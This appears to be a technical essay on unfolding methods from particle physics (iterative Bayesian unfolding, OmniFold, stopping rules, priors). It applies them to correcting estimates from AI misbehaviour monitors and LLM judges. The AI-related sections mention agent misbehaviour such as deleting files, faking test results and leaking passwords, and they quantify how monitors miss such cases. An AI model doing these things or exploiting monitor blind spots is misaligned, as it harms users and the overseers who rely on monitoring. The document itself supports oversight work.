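Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) still regularly use versions of IBU. *Measurement of inclusive dijet cross-sections in proton-proton collisions* (2025), from the ATLAS experiment, counts collisions that produce at least two jets. The researchers built the response matrix from simulated events in which they could match the two leading jets before and after detector simulation. They then applied a modified version of IBU, with one iteration for one set of histograms and two for another. To check for bias, they adjusted the simulation, unfolded its detector-level output and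 compared the result with the adjusted true distribution.

A newer measurement, *A fully differential charged-particle phase-space measurement of Z+jets production in pp collisions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026), uses IBU only as a cross-check, because its main result has far too many dimensions to bin. It studied collisions that produced a Z boson, a heavy particle that can decay into two muons. Muons are easy to identify, and a Z boson that flies off sideways at high speed must recoil against one or more jets, so selecting events by their muons gives a clean sample of jets. About 247,000 events passed the selection, and the researchers expected about 0.25% of them to be background.

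The researchers wanted to correct the momentum and direction of every charged particle at once, instead of a few summary quantities. An average event has about 50 charged particles with three coordinates each, or 150 numbers. Even with two bins for each number, the histogram would have more than 10^45 cells, so nearly all would be empty and nobody could fill in the response matrix.

### OmniFold

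ATLAS used OmniFold, which replaces the bins with weights on individual simulated events. The easiest way to understand OmniFold is to rewrite IBU in terms of weights, as Milton and colleagues do.

Suppose the physicists in the worked example simulate 500 events in A and 500 in B. The simulated detector should report 450 events in output 1 and 400 in output 2. The real detector reported 500 and 360. To make the simulation match, they give each simulated event in output 1 a weight of 500 / 450 = 1.11 and each one in output 2 a weight of 360 / 400 = 0.90.

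They then average the weights in each true bin. Of every 90 recorded events from A, 70 have a weight of 1.11 and 20 have a weight of 0.90, so the average is 1.064. Multiplying the 500 simulated events in A by this gives 532. The average for B is 0.953, which gives 476. Both estimates match the first pass of IBU. Applying the average weight to lost events as well has the same effect as dividing by the efficiency.

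OmniFold keeps these two steps but doesn't use bins, so it learns the weights with classifiers, usually neural networks. The first classifier is trained to distinguish real events from simulated ones using only what the detector recorded. Suppose the two samples have equal total weight, and the classifier gives a certain kind of event a 60% chance of being real. Such events are then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as common in the real data as in the simulation, so the simulated ones get a weight of 1.5. This ratio corresponds to 500 / 450 in the worked example.

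Each simulated event also has a record of its true properties, so its weight carries over to them. But two simulated events with the same true properties can have different weights, because the detector may have recorded them differently. A second classifier averages these weights by learning to distinguish the original simulated events from the same events with their new weights, using only the true properties. Its output gives one weight for each set of true properties, and the next pass starts from the simulation with these weights.

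In the limit of infinitely narrow bins, IBU and OmniFold are mathematically the same method. Milton and colleagues tested this by giving a version of OmniFold the same binned data as IBU. The results agreed, apart from small differences caused by randomness in training the classifiers. They also compared the methods on a simulated problem where the detector lost more than a third of the events. IBU and the unbinned versions came within about 10% of the truth over most of the range, and all did worse at the edges, where there were few events.

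ATLAS ran OmniFold for seven passes. The published result is a set of weighted simulated events, which other physicists can use to calculate quantities that nobody chose in advance. For example, the ATLAS researchers counted the charged particles in each event, although they had not given the networks this number. Two standard simulation programs were wrong by as much as 50% in places, one predicting too many particles and the other too few.

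To test the method, the researchers generated artificial data with one of these programs and unfolded it using the other. The results were consistent with the known true distributions for the 26 quantities they checked. They were also consistent with the truth in a region where the program used for unfolding predicted only about a tenth of the true number of events. On the real data, IBU, OmniFold and an earlier version that unfolded 24 quantities at once gave consistent results for the momentum of the muon pair.

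This flexibility requires a lot of computing and data. The researchers trained many thousands of neural networks, which took about 400,000 GPU hours. There were too few real events to train good classifiers from scratch, so they first trained the networks on about 14 million simulated events to tell the two simulation programs apart. They advise users to put at least 5,000 effective events in each bin of any histogram made from the result. IBU needs only a few lines of arithmetic for the two-bin problem above, and an AI monitor with a handful of severity grades is much closer to that problem than to the ATLAS one.

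OmniFold also can't correct for properties that the detector doesn't record. The ATLAS detector responds a little differently to pions, kaons and protons, but the measurement doesn't distinguish between them, so the result keeps the mixture the simulation assumed. The researchers estimated the possible error by changing the simulated mixture to match the other simulation program's and unfolding again. Putting insecure code and specification gaming in one category creates a similar problem for an AI monitor.

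## When to stop iterating and which prior to choose

Each pass of IBU fits the data more closely, and so also fits more of the noise. Stopping early limits the noise but leaves the estimate between the prior and the best fit.

Suppose the true numbers in the worked example are 600 for bin A and 400 for bin B, so the detector reports on average 500 events in output 1 and 360 in output 2. If chance changes these counts to 520 and 340, the estimates the algorithm converges to shift by about +42 for A and -47 for B. The estimates after the second pass shift by only +20 and -23, so stopping there roughly halves the effect of the noise. But even when the counts are exactly average, the second pass gives 551 and 455, which are off by -49 and +55.

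This table shows how the estimate for bin A changes over iterations that start from a flat prior. The standard error covers Poisson noise in the counts, and the total error combines the standard error with the bias. Coverage is how often a 95% interval based on the standard error alone would contain the true value of 600.

| Passes | Estimate for A | Bias | Standard error | Total error | Coverage |
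|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 532 | -68 | 20 | 71 | 8% |
| 2 | 551 | -49 | 24 | 55 | 46% |
| 5 | 581 | -19 | 31 | 36 | 91% |
| 10 | 596 | -4 | 35 | 36 | 95% |
| Limit | 600 | 0 | 37 | 37 | 95% |

The total error is smallest after seven passes, at about 35, compared with the 37 it approaches as the number of passes grows. Stopping early gains almost nothing here because this detector separates the two bins fairly well and inverting its matrix doesn't magnify noise much. Stopping early helps far more when there are dozens of narrow bins.

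### How much the prior matters

The choice of prior can matter more than the noise. In the A/B example, the first pass gives 532 and 476 with a flat prior, but 170 and 884 with a prior of 1:9. The 1:9 prior takes nine passes to get closer to the truth than the flat prior gets in two.

If the algorithm runs for long enough, the prior usually stops mattering. Licciardi and Quilain (2021), in *A data-driven convergence criterion for iterative unfolding of smeared spectra*, note that the limit is the same for every prior, as long as the detector's outputs contain enough information to tell the true categories apart. (The prior must also give every category some share.) An analyst who stops after a few passes gets a mixture of prior and data. These are the results of four passes on the same counts of 500 and 360:

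| Prior ratio, A to B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 574 | 429 |
| 1:9 | 397 | 629 |
| 1:999 | 15 | 1,059 |
| 0:1 | 0 | 1,075 |

The last row never changes because each pass can only multiply its starting zero. A tiny prior share is almost as bad over a few passes, because each pass in this example multiplies A's estimate by only about 1.9 when that estimate is near zero.

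An analyst who believes that some kind of misbehaviour has never happened should still give it a share of the prior, and probably not a tiny one, because unfolding cannot raise a prior of zero. A zero can also get in by accident, when the prior comes from a simulation that happened to produce no events in some bin. The unfolded result will then have none there either.

Physicists usually take the prior from a simulation. RooUnfold, an unfolding package that many of them use, does this by default. In *Unfolding algorithms and tests using RooUnfold*, Adye (2011) expected this choice to need fewer iterations than a flat prior without biasing the final result. Adye advises that four iterations are usually enough and that the exact number makes little difference, though in principle the analyst should tune it to the number of events and the choice of bins.

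This advice is reasonable when the simulation is roughly right and most events stay in their own bin, but less safe otherwise. From the 1:9 prior, a fifth pass would raise the estimate for A from 397 to 452, so the number of passes matters a lot. Nobody has a simulation of AI misbehaviour as good as the ones physicists have for well-understood collisions, so an analyst of monitoring data should probably not rely on four passes.

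### Stopping rules in ATLAS measurements

Richter (2017), in *Measurements of ZZ production with the ATLAS detector*, used IBU to study collisions that produce two Z bosons, each of which decays into two electrons or two muons. These collisions are rare, and the statistical uncertainty was 85% in one bin and between 5% and 41% in the others, so there was good reason to limit the noise.

Richter chose the bins before choosing the number of iterations, since wide bins also regularise the result. Each bin needed at least 10 expected events. In most bins, at least about 70% of the recorded events had to belong there.

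Richter next estimated the bias from stopping early. He adjusted the simulated true distribution with a smooth polynomial until its folded version matched the data. He then unfolded that version as if it were real data, without giving the algorithm the adjustment. Because he knew the adjusted distribution exactly, the difference between it and the unfolded result gave the bias in each bin.

The number of iterations had to meet three conditions:

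- The bias had to be very small, around 1% to 2% wherever possible.
- The unfolded result, folded back through the response matrix, had to match the data to within their statistical uncertainty. This is the refolding check.
- The statistical uncertainty could not be much smaller than that of a simple correction that scales each bin separately and ignores events that move between bins.

The last condition ruled out using only one iteration. Richter thought this condition was too cautious, because the count in one bin contains information about its neighbours. He reported that ATLAS members were still arguing about it.

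Two iterations were enough for 15 of the 20 quantities listed, and the other five needed three. The estimated bias was below 1% in almost all bins but reached 22% in a few. One of these was the lowest bin for the combined mass of the two leading jets, where the simulation matched the data poorly. This is expected, because the bias from stopping early is largest where the prior is most wrong.

A weakness of the bias estimate is that someone has to choose the polynomial. Richter used polynomials of order one to five and acknowledged that deciding which bumps in the data are real and which are noise is subjective. If the true distribution has a narrow peak that the polynomial smooths away, the test will omit that peak and understate the bias there.

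Other ATLAS measurements used different tests:

- *Measurement of ZZ production in pp collisions* at an earlier stage of the collider is the simplest case. *Measurement of ZZ production in pp collisions at sqrt(s)=7 TeV* (2012) used three iterations and counted the difference between the third and the fourth as an extra uncertainty. It also repeated the unfolding with a second simulation program.
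- *Measurement of ZZ production in the ℓℓνν final state* (2019) used two iterations and compared the results from three priors: a constant one, the simulated one and the observed distribution. They suggested a bias below 1% in almost all bins.
- *Measurements of differential cross sections of Higgs boson production through gluon fusion* (2023) required the ratio of bias to uncertainty to be below a threshold in every bin.

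Comparing the estimates from different priors is a good test because it directly measures how much they depend on the starting point, although it can miss a bias that all the priors share. Comparing successive iterations is a weaker test because, when the algorithm converges slowly, each step is small even if the estimate is still far from the limit.

### When the refolding check fails to help

The refolding check can also pass when the estimate is badly wrong. In the A/B example, the observed counts of 500 and 360 would typically vary by about 22 and 19. The third pass predicts outputs of 483 and 377, which are within that range, even though its estimate for A is still 36 too low.

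The invented monitor whose severity labels are right only 55% of the time is a much worse case. With 600 minor and 400 serious sessions, it reports 510 and 490 on average. Starting from a flat prior, the first pass of IBU gives 501 minor and 499 serious, so each count is wrong by 99 sessions. The estimate still passes the check, because folding it back predicts about 500 of each, and the gap of about 10 from the reported counts is within the chance variation of about 16.

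The first-pass estimate also looks very precise. A change of 16 in the monitor's count moves it by only 1.6, so a 95% interval would run from about 498 to 504. The analyst has essentially reported the prior with a tiny error bar. Each further pass closes only about 1% of the gap, so the estimate is still 504 after four passes, and comparing successive passes would wrongly suggest that the algorithm had converged.

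The refolding check was more informative in the ZZ study because most events stayed in their own bins. *Measurement of ZZ production cross-sections in the four-lepton final state* (2023), a later ATLAS analysis that used two iterations, also attributes its bias below 1% to how precisely the detector measures the relevant quantities. An AI monitor that often confuses two categories would need a different test, and the best is probably to unfold from several very different priors.

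### Smoothing between passes

An alternative to stopping early is to smooth the estimate after each pass before using it as the next prior. *Iterative-Bayesian unfolding of isotopic cosmic-ray fluxes measured by AMS-02* (Bueno, Barão and Vecchi, 2022) does this for a particle detector on the International Space Station. The detector measures the speed of cosmic rays, which helps physicists distinguish isotopes, forms of the same element with different masses. It uses different instruments for three speed ranges, so the unfolded results need to agree where the ranges overlap.

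The researchers tested the method on simulated data whose true answer they knew. They began with a flat prior. After each pass, they fitted one smooth curve, which they also call a spline, to the results from all three ranges and used it as the prior for the next pass. They also smoothed the response matrix, because the limited number of simulated events had made it noisy.

They stopped when another pass would barely change the result. They numbered the passes from zero, so stopping at "iteration 2" means three passes. In the fourth pass, the squared relative changes in the estimates, summed over all bins, came to about 10^-8. The result was within 1% of the true flux over the whole range.

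The tiny change between passes shows only that the procedure had converged. The comparison with the known flux shows that the result was also correct, but this was a fairly easy test. The researchers took both the formula for the simulated flux and the model for the smoothing curve from the same earlier paper, so the curve could probably match the true flux almost exactly. An unexpected bump in a real flux would be harder to recover.

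Smoothing makes the algorithm converge to a compromise between the data and the smooth curve, rather than to the best fit to the data, noise included. Extra passes therefore no longer bring all the noise back. D'Agostini also prefers this approach, and recommends fitting a low-order polynomial after every pass except the last, so that genuine peaks can still appear in the final result. He ran 20 passes in his tests, and the later ones gave almost indistinguishable results.

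Adye disagrees, and RooUnfold leaves smoothing off by default because it hadn't proved necessary and can bias the result. Smoothing also needs categories with a natural order, such as energies or severity grades, although a monitor may use only three grades. Deleting files, faking test results and leaking passwords have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect the numbers of sessions with each to follow a smooth curve.

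### A data-driven stopping rule

Analysts who choose the number of iterations by simulation alone assume that the simulation resembles the real data. Licciardi and Quilain developed their rule for neutrino measurements, where different simulation programs can disagree considerably. They say that simulation studies usually give a number below five, and that this may be too few if the true distribution is further from the prior than any the analyst tested.

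Their rule compares the estimate with the limit of the algorithm. An analyst can find the limit by running many more passes, and it doesn't depend on the prior. Let t_k be the estimated distribution after k passes and t_∞ the limit. The squared distance between them is

D²(k) = (t_k − t_∞)ᵀ V_k⁻¹ (t_k − t_∞)

Here V_k is the covariance matrix of t_k, which describes the size of its statistical errors and how they are correlated between bins. The superscript T turns the column of differences into a row. With a single bin, D would be the difference divided by the standard error.

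The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable bias. The researchers measured the squared bias in the same way as D², divided it by the number of bins, and allowed a value of 0.2.
2. Simulate data from several plausible true distributions and unfold them all from the same prior.
3. For each distribution, find the first pass at which the bias is acceptable, and record the average D² per bin at that pass.
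4. Use the smallest of these values as the threshold.
5. Unfold the real data and stop at the first pass where D² per bin is below the threshold.

They tried this on an invented distribution with two peaks, using 12 true bins and 20 outputs. The plausible alternatives had peaks that were closer together, wider, smaller or in different places. These took between three and nine passes to reach an acceptable bias. The average D² per bin at that point ranged from 2.08 to 22.1, so the threshold was 2.08.

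They then applied the threshold to simulated data in which both peaks had shifted. Without noise, the iteration stopped after two passes if the prior was the true distribution, five if it was the original, unshifted distribution and six if it was flat. With one random set of noisy data, it stopped after 11, 9 and 13 passes for the same three priors. So the number of passes depends on the data and the prior, and can be much higher than four.

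The rule isn't fully data-driven, because the threshold comes from simulations. If the truth is very different from all of the simulated alternatives, the threshold may be too generous. Still, the simulations only determine how close to the limit the iterations must get, and the limit itself comes from the real data.

In the A/B example with average counts, the bias first falls below the acceptable level of 0.2 per bin at the sixth pass, which gives estimates of 586 and 415. After two passes, the bias is about 5.7 per bin, nearly 30 times that level.

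### Intervals that are too narrow

Stopping early lowers the standard error but adds a bias that the standard error doesn't include. In the A/B example, a 95% interval after two passes runs from about 504 to 597 on average, just below the true value of 600. Over repeated experiments, such intervals would contain the true value less than half the time.

Licciardi and Quilain measured the same effect for one of their two-peak distributions. Coverage was poor below about 10 passes. Between 10 and 20 passes, regions meant to contain the whole true distribution 68% of the time contained it more than 60% of the time, and regions meant to contain it 90% of the time did so more than 80% of the time. Coverage was correct after about 20 passes.

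To correct for this, they multiply the covariance matrix by one plus the allowed bias. With a limit of 0.2, this widens each interval by about 10%. The adjustment worked well in their tests when the squared bias per bin was at most about 1. It would not be enough for the second pass of the A/B example, where the bias is several times that.

An error in the response matrix also biases the limit that the iterations converge to. When the researchers estimated the matrix from 10,000 simulated events, the squared bias per bin in the limit was about 0.6. It fell to 0.1 with 100,000 events and 0.02 with a million. Running more passes can't remove this bias, because each pass brings the estimate closer to the biased limit.

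These numbers don't transfer directly to an AI monitor, since a monitor with three severity grades has far fewer entries to estimate than a 12-by-20 matrix. But the analyst would still need to include uncertainty about the response matrix in the intervals. In one of the researchers' tests, the simulation blurred measurements about 10% less than the detector did. Allowing for uncertainty about the blur reduced the squared bias per bin from 0.25 to 0.05, because the intervals became wider.

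### Is the method Bayesian?

Kuusela calls the "Bayesian" in IBU's name a misnomer. Bayesian inference combines a prior with the data once to get a probability for each possible answer. IBU uses the same data in every pass and produces a single estimate, which depends less and less on the prior. Licciardi and Quilain describe the prior as "nothing but the initial condition" and point out that the algorithm doesn't need a Bayesian interpretation to work.

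D'Agostini agrees that using the same data twice doesn't seem very Bayesian, but he defends it by arguing that the prior in IBU isn't the one a Bayesian would really want. A full Bayesian analysis of the A/B example would give a probability to every possible pair of true numbers, such as 600 and 400 or 250 and 900, and a flat prior would make all these pairs equally likely. IBU instead starts from a single distribution, and choosing a flat one amounts to a strong belief that A and B contain equal numbers of events.

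Physicists rarely hold that belief, so D'Agostini thinks stopping after one pass is less Bayesian than continuing. He regards iteration as a practical way to approximate the result of a flat prior over all possible distributions, which he found too hard to calculate directly. His 2010 program lets users supply a function that draws whole distributions at random from their prior beliefs, but he warned that writing one might not be easy.

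This is a good argument for iterating, but it doesn't explain when to stop. With a flat prior over all distributions, the most probable distribution is the one with the highest likelihood, which is the noisy limit physicists are trying to avoid. D'Agostini's reason for stopping is that wild oscillations aren't physically plausible. That is also a prior belief, but the analyst expresses it only through the number of passes. It is hard to say what belief about the true distribution corresponds to stopping after three passes instead of four.

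Choudalakis (2012), in *Fully Bayesian Unfolding*, instead puts this belief directly into the prior. The probability of a true distribution t, given the observed counts d, is

P(t | d) ∝ P(d | t) e^(−αS(t))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(d | t) is the likelihood, and S(t) measures a property the analyst considers implausible, such as large jumps between neighbouring bins. The number α sets how strongly the prior penalises that property, and α = 0 gives a flat prior. The method does not iterate, and it gives a probability for every possible t. Choudalakis observes that the "convergence criterion" in IBU serves to prevent convergence, because if convergence were the goal, more iterations could only help.

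In the A/B example, an analyst might believe that the two bins usually contain similar numbers, and so choose a bell-curve prior for the difference between A and B, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100. The data alone suggest a difference of 200, with a standard error of about 65. Combining the two gives a difference of about 140, with a standard deviation of about 54. Stopping IBU after four passes from a flat prior gives a similar difference, 145. But with the fully Bayesian method, a reader can see exactly what the prior assumes and, if that seems unreasonable, recalculate with a different one.

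*Fully Bayesian Unfolding with Regularization* (2020) uses the same kind of prior with an adjustable strength. *Regularized Unfolding of gamma-ray Spectra for Nuclear Physics Applications* (2025) draws a similar distinction between its own explicit regularisation and the implicit regularisation of the method most commonly used for one kind of gamma-ray data.

An openly stated prior can still be wrong. Choudalakis tested four kinds of prior on a steeply falling distribution with an unexpected bump. Three favoured various kinds of flatness or smoothness, and the fourth favoured distributions close to a simulation that had no bump. All four made the error bars smaller, but they either obscured the bump or left it as wide as it was in the blurred data. A flat prior recovered the right width, but with error bars so large that the bump was hard to see.

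The prior that favours the simulation can also make the error bars as small as the analyst likes, however few events there are. If the simulation is wrong, the result will be precise but wrong, as it was after the first pass of IBU with the 55% monitor.

Choudalakis recommends that physicists publish the prior, the response matrix and the original counts, and show the result with a flat prior even if they prefer another. He also advises against unfolding when the aim is to test a hypothesis.

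The fully Bayesian method is difficult in practice mainly because the number of possible distributions grows very quickly with the number of bins, so the analyst has to explore them by random sampling. This is a much smaller obstacle for an AI monitor with three or four categories. Gelman and Carpenter's analysis of the Santa Clara survey was a fully Bayesian calculation with two categories.

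## Correcting the verdicts of language-model judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that decides whether another model's output is faulty or harmful. Judges cost far less than human reviewers, so developers often report the share of outputs a judge approves as if it were the true share. But like any detector, a judge has a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate. Analysts estimate both from a calibration set, usually a small sample of outputs labelled by both people and the judge.

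*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The score is accurate only for a model that is right 75% of the time. The score also understates differences between models, because ten points of real improvement raise it by only six.

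### Intervals that include calibration error

Lee and colleagues correct the score with the Rogan-Gladen formula, as the Santa Clara survey did. They also use the survey's variance formula for their interval, so it accounts for chance error in both the calibration set and the judged answers. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, they first add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the count of judged answers.

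They simulated 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones for calibration, using the judge above and 21 true accuracies. Their intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. At all but a few accuracies, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did. For a model that is right half the time, the corrected interval is about ±10 percentage points, and three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set. Judging a million answers instead of 1,000 would only narrow the interval to ±9 points.

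The researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. They estimated how often each of six models won, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Intervals can be much wider than that. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) applied the same correction to judges that rated whether models endorsed authoritarian statements. Its estimate for one model, EuroLLM 9B, was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. An answer counted as authoritarian only if three judges agreed. This rule probably lowered sensitivity as well as false alarms, and the lower sensitivity would have widened the intervals.

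Correcting a judge that gives grades requires a full response matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-step review scale, with a judge that favoured the middle grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, when the true number was 250. Inverting a matrix estimated from 200 labelled papers reduced the average to 265, but the results varied about five times as much from run to run.

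Physicists have a similar problem when they estimate a response matrix from simulated events. Kuusela (2024), in *Response Matrix Estimation in Unfolding Differential Cross Sections*, points out that the usual method, counting events, is very noisy where there are few of them, and proposes borrowing information from nearby bins. In a test with 40 bins, most ways of estimating the matrix worked about equally well after five passes of IBU, but after 5,000 passes the better estimates gave clearly better results.

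For an AI monitor, the matrix column with the least data is usually the one for serious misbehaviour. If reviewers have found only 20 serious cases and the monitor catches 60% of them, the standard error on that rate is 11 percentage points. Borrowing data from the neighbouring severity grade might help, but only if the monitor treats the two grades similarly.

### What the labels cost

Rare misbehaviour requires a very precise false-alarm rate. If the rate is f and people label n harmless sessions, its standard error is the square root of f(1 − f)/n. To know a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points, an investigator needs

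n = 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0001² = 990,000

harmless sessions. For the monitor of the opening example, this adds an error of about 13 sessions to the estimate of 100 bad ones in 100,000.

Ignoring the monitor would take far less work. People could estimate the true rate with the same standard error by reading about 62,000 random sessions and counting the bad ones. Harmless sessions add almost no noise to a direct count, but they add noise to the monitor-based estimate because one in a hundred triggers the monitor.

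Lee and colleagues worked out when using human labels to calibrate a judge gives a more precise estimate than estimating the rate directly from the same number of random human labels. They assumed that the judge could read unlimited outputs for free and was equally accurate on good and bad ones. Under these assumptions, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time to help. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 0.1%, the judge would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

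None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough. Chatbot Arena is hard partly because it records people's preferences, and even a perfect judge couldn't predict every voter's taste.

An investigator who can choose which cases to label can get a somewhat more precise estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then using the judge's estimated error rates to divide the remaining labels. For the opening monitor, the best split is about 250 harmless sessions for every misbehaving one. Their shortcut for finding the split gives about 20 to 1 because it uses the flag rate in place of the true rate, but the standard error is almost the same. An even split would make the standard error about 40% larger.

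### Showing that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that failures are rarer than some limit. The simplest way is for people to check n random cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

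When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 300 clean cases, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and with 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. If the reviewers find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes the reviewers would recognise a failure. If they miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. For the same reason, the rule can't bound the failure rate using a judge that never flags anything, unless someone has measured that judge's sensitivity.

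Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test that uses a judge's flags instead. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is α. A model exactly at the limit should produce a flag rate of

α′ = f + (s − f)α

where s is the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The flag rate has to be below α′ by a margin that allows for chance errors. If developers accept a 5% risk of approving a model that is actually over the limit, the flag rate must be below

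c = α′ − 1.645 √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here n is the number of judged cases, n₁ the number of labelled failures and n₀ the number of labelled successes.

Suppose a company wants to use the opening monitor to show that fewer than 0.2% of 100,000 sessions are bad. It has labelled 10,000 harmless sessions and 100 misbehaving ones. If exactly 0.2% were bad, the monitor would raise 1,158 flags on average, but the margin for statistical error lowers the passing threshold to 985. Agents that never misbehaved would trigger about 1,000 false alarms, so they would fail the test more often than not. If the company knew both error rates exactly, the threshold would be 1,102. Feng and colleagues call this kind of difference the "Oracle Gap".

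By the rule of three, 1,500 clean sessions would be enough to show the same thing. But this test is also strict, because agents with a true rate of 0.1% would pass it only about 22% of the time.

The researchers tried their test on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, using small open models. It kept the risk of wrongly approving a model at about the intended 5%. With a good judge, it correctly approved more models than a test using only human labels, but with a poor judge it correctly approved fewer. The researchers claim a guarantee for finite samples in the abstract, but their theorem allows some extra risk that shrinks as the samples grow. They also warn that their approximation may be less accurate when failures are rare, as they usually are in misbehaviour monitoring.

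### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

With few human labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the true ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the damage by restricting both rates to a plausible range. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the human labels to calculate a 75% interval for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-alarm rate. For example, if the judge flagged 8 of 10 labelled failures, the interval for its sensitivity is about 60% to 88%.
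2. Write down the likelihood of all the data, including the outputs that only the judge has read.
3. Find the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make this likelihood as large as possible, keeping both error rates inside their intervals.

IBU also moves towards the maximum of a likelihood, but it treats the response matrix as known. Here the analyst estimates the matrix together with the true rate. The bounds are a form of regularisation. Like stopping IBU early, they reduce noise but add some bias.

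In the simpler case, the analyst fixes both error rates at single values. If those values are slightly wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data there is, so fixing them only helps in small samples. When failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate much more than an equal error in the sensitivity, by a factor of 999 at a true failure rate of 0.1%.

On the comment and chatbot data, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that didn't divide up the data, about as much as 10% more human labels would. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The gains are modest, and the theory doesn't cover using the same labels both to set the bounds and in the likelihood.

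### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use a response matrix at all. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the analyst takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on a smaller sample:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

In the opening example, the monitor flags 1.079% of sessions. In a random sample, the rate of bad sessions according to human reviewers would on average be 0.979 percentage points lower than the monitor's. Subtracting this difference from 1.079% gives the true rate of 0.1%.

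If the labelled sample is drawn at random from the current traffic, the PPI estimate is right on average whatever kinds of error the judge makes, because the sample measures the combined effect of those errors directly. Feng and colleagues found that PPI usually performed better than their own test, which they kept mainly because it shows how good the judge is.

But PPI can't get much information out of a poor judge. With 10,000 labelled sessions, its estimate of the number of bad sessions, which is really 100, would have a standard error of about 100. An estimate from the labels alone would have a standard error of about 32. A later version, PPI++, uses the data to choose how much weight to give the judge. The best weight here is about 0.07, which reduces the standard error only from 32 to 31.

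PPI can also go wrong if the labels come from an older sample with a different true rate. Lee and colleagues tested this using the judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, on a model that was right 50% of the time. PPI's average estimate was 40% when 25% of the labelled answers were correct, and 60% when 75% were. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 50%, because it uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers.

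### Auditing flagged and unflagged cases separately

A monitor can also help by showing reviewers where to look. Suppose they read all 1,079 flagged sessions in the opening example and find the 80 bad ones. They then read 10,000 of the 98,921 unflagged sessions, chosen at random. Since 20 unflagged sessions are bad, they should find about two. Each represents about ten bad unflagged sessions, so if they find two, the estimated total is about 80 + 20 = 100.

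This table compares the standard errors for a batch of 100,000 sessions, 100 of them bad:

| Method | Human labels | Standard error, in sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the flag count with known error rates | Unlimited | 40 |
| Read random sessions | 11,079 | 28 |
| Read all flagged sessions and 10,000 unflagged ones | 11,079 | 13 |

The audit does better than even a perfectly calibrated monitor because it removes false alarms one by one instead of subtracting their expected number.

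Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged sessions. About 12% of the time, the reviewers will find no bad sessions among them, but they shouldn't conclude from this that the monitor missed nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged sessions, or about 30, could still be bad, so the total could be as high as 110.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe a more general version, in which the chance of an audit can depend on the judge's verdict and on features of the session, such as its length. Their estimate is the average over all sessions of

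m + (R/φ)(Y − m)

Here m is a model's predicted probability that the session is bad, and φ is the probability that reviewers audit it. R is 1 if they audit it and 0 if they don't, and Y is their label, 1 for bad and 0 for harmless. If an audited session had a 10% chance of being audited, the error in its prediction counts ten times. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the investigator knows φ and doesn't use a session's own label when making that session's prediction.

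To get the most from a fixed number of audits, φ should be proportional to the square root of m(1 − m), up to a maximum of 1. Before that maximum applies, this rule makes a flagged session in the opening example about 18 times as likely to be audited as an unflagged one. With 11,079 audits, the rule gives the same design as above, which audits every flagged session and about a tenth of the others.

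An ordinary 95% interval becomes less reliable if auditors check the results every day and stop once it looks decisive. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, such an interval, recalculated after each of 3,000 sessions, contained the true value at every check in only about 54% of runs. They offer another interval that allows constant checking. It contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of runs, but was wider on average at the end.

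In a simulation of eight equally good systems working on 400 tasks from 40 code repositories, treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 19% of runs. Allowing for similarity between tasks from the same repository cut this to 3.5%. The rule of three also assumes independence, but 3,000 clean sessions on thirty similar tasks are much weaker evidence than 3,000 on varied ones.

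### When the judge's error rates change

Correction allows for a change in how common misbehaviour is, but not for a change in the response matrix. This table shows what happens if an investigator keeps using a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% for the opening monitor:

| What changes | Bad sessions | Flags | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1,079 | 100 |
| Misbehaviour doubles | 200 | 1,158 | 200 |
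| False-alarm rate rises to 1.1% | 100 | 1,179 | 226 |
| Sensitivity falls to 40% | 100 | 1,039 | 49 |

To tell these cases apart, someone has to label new sessions.

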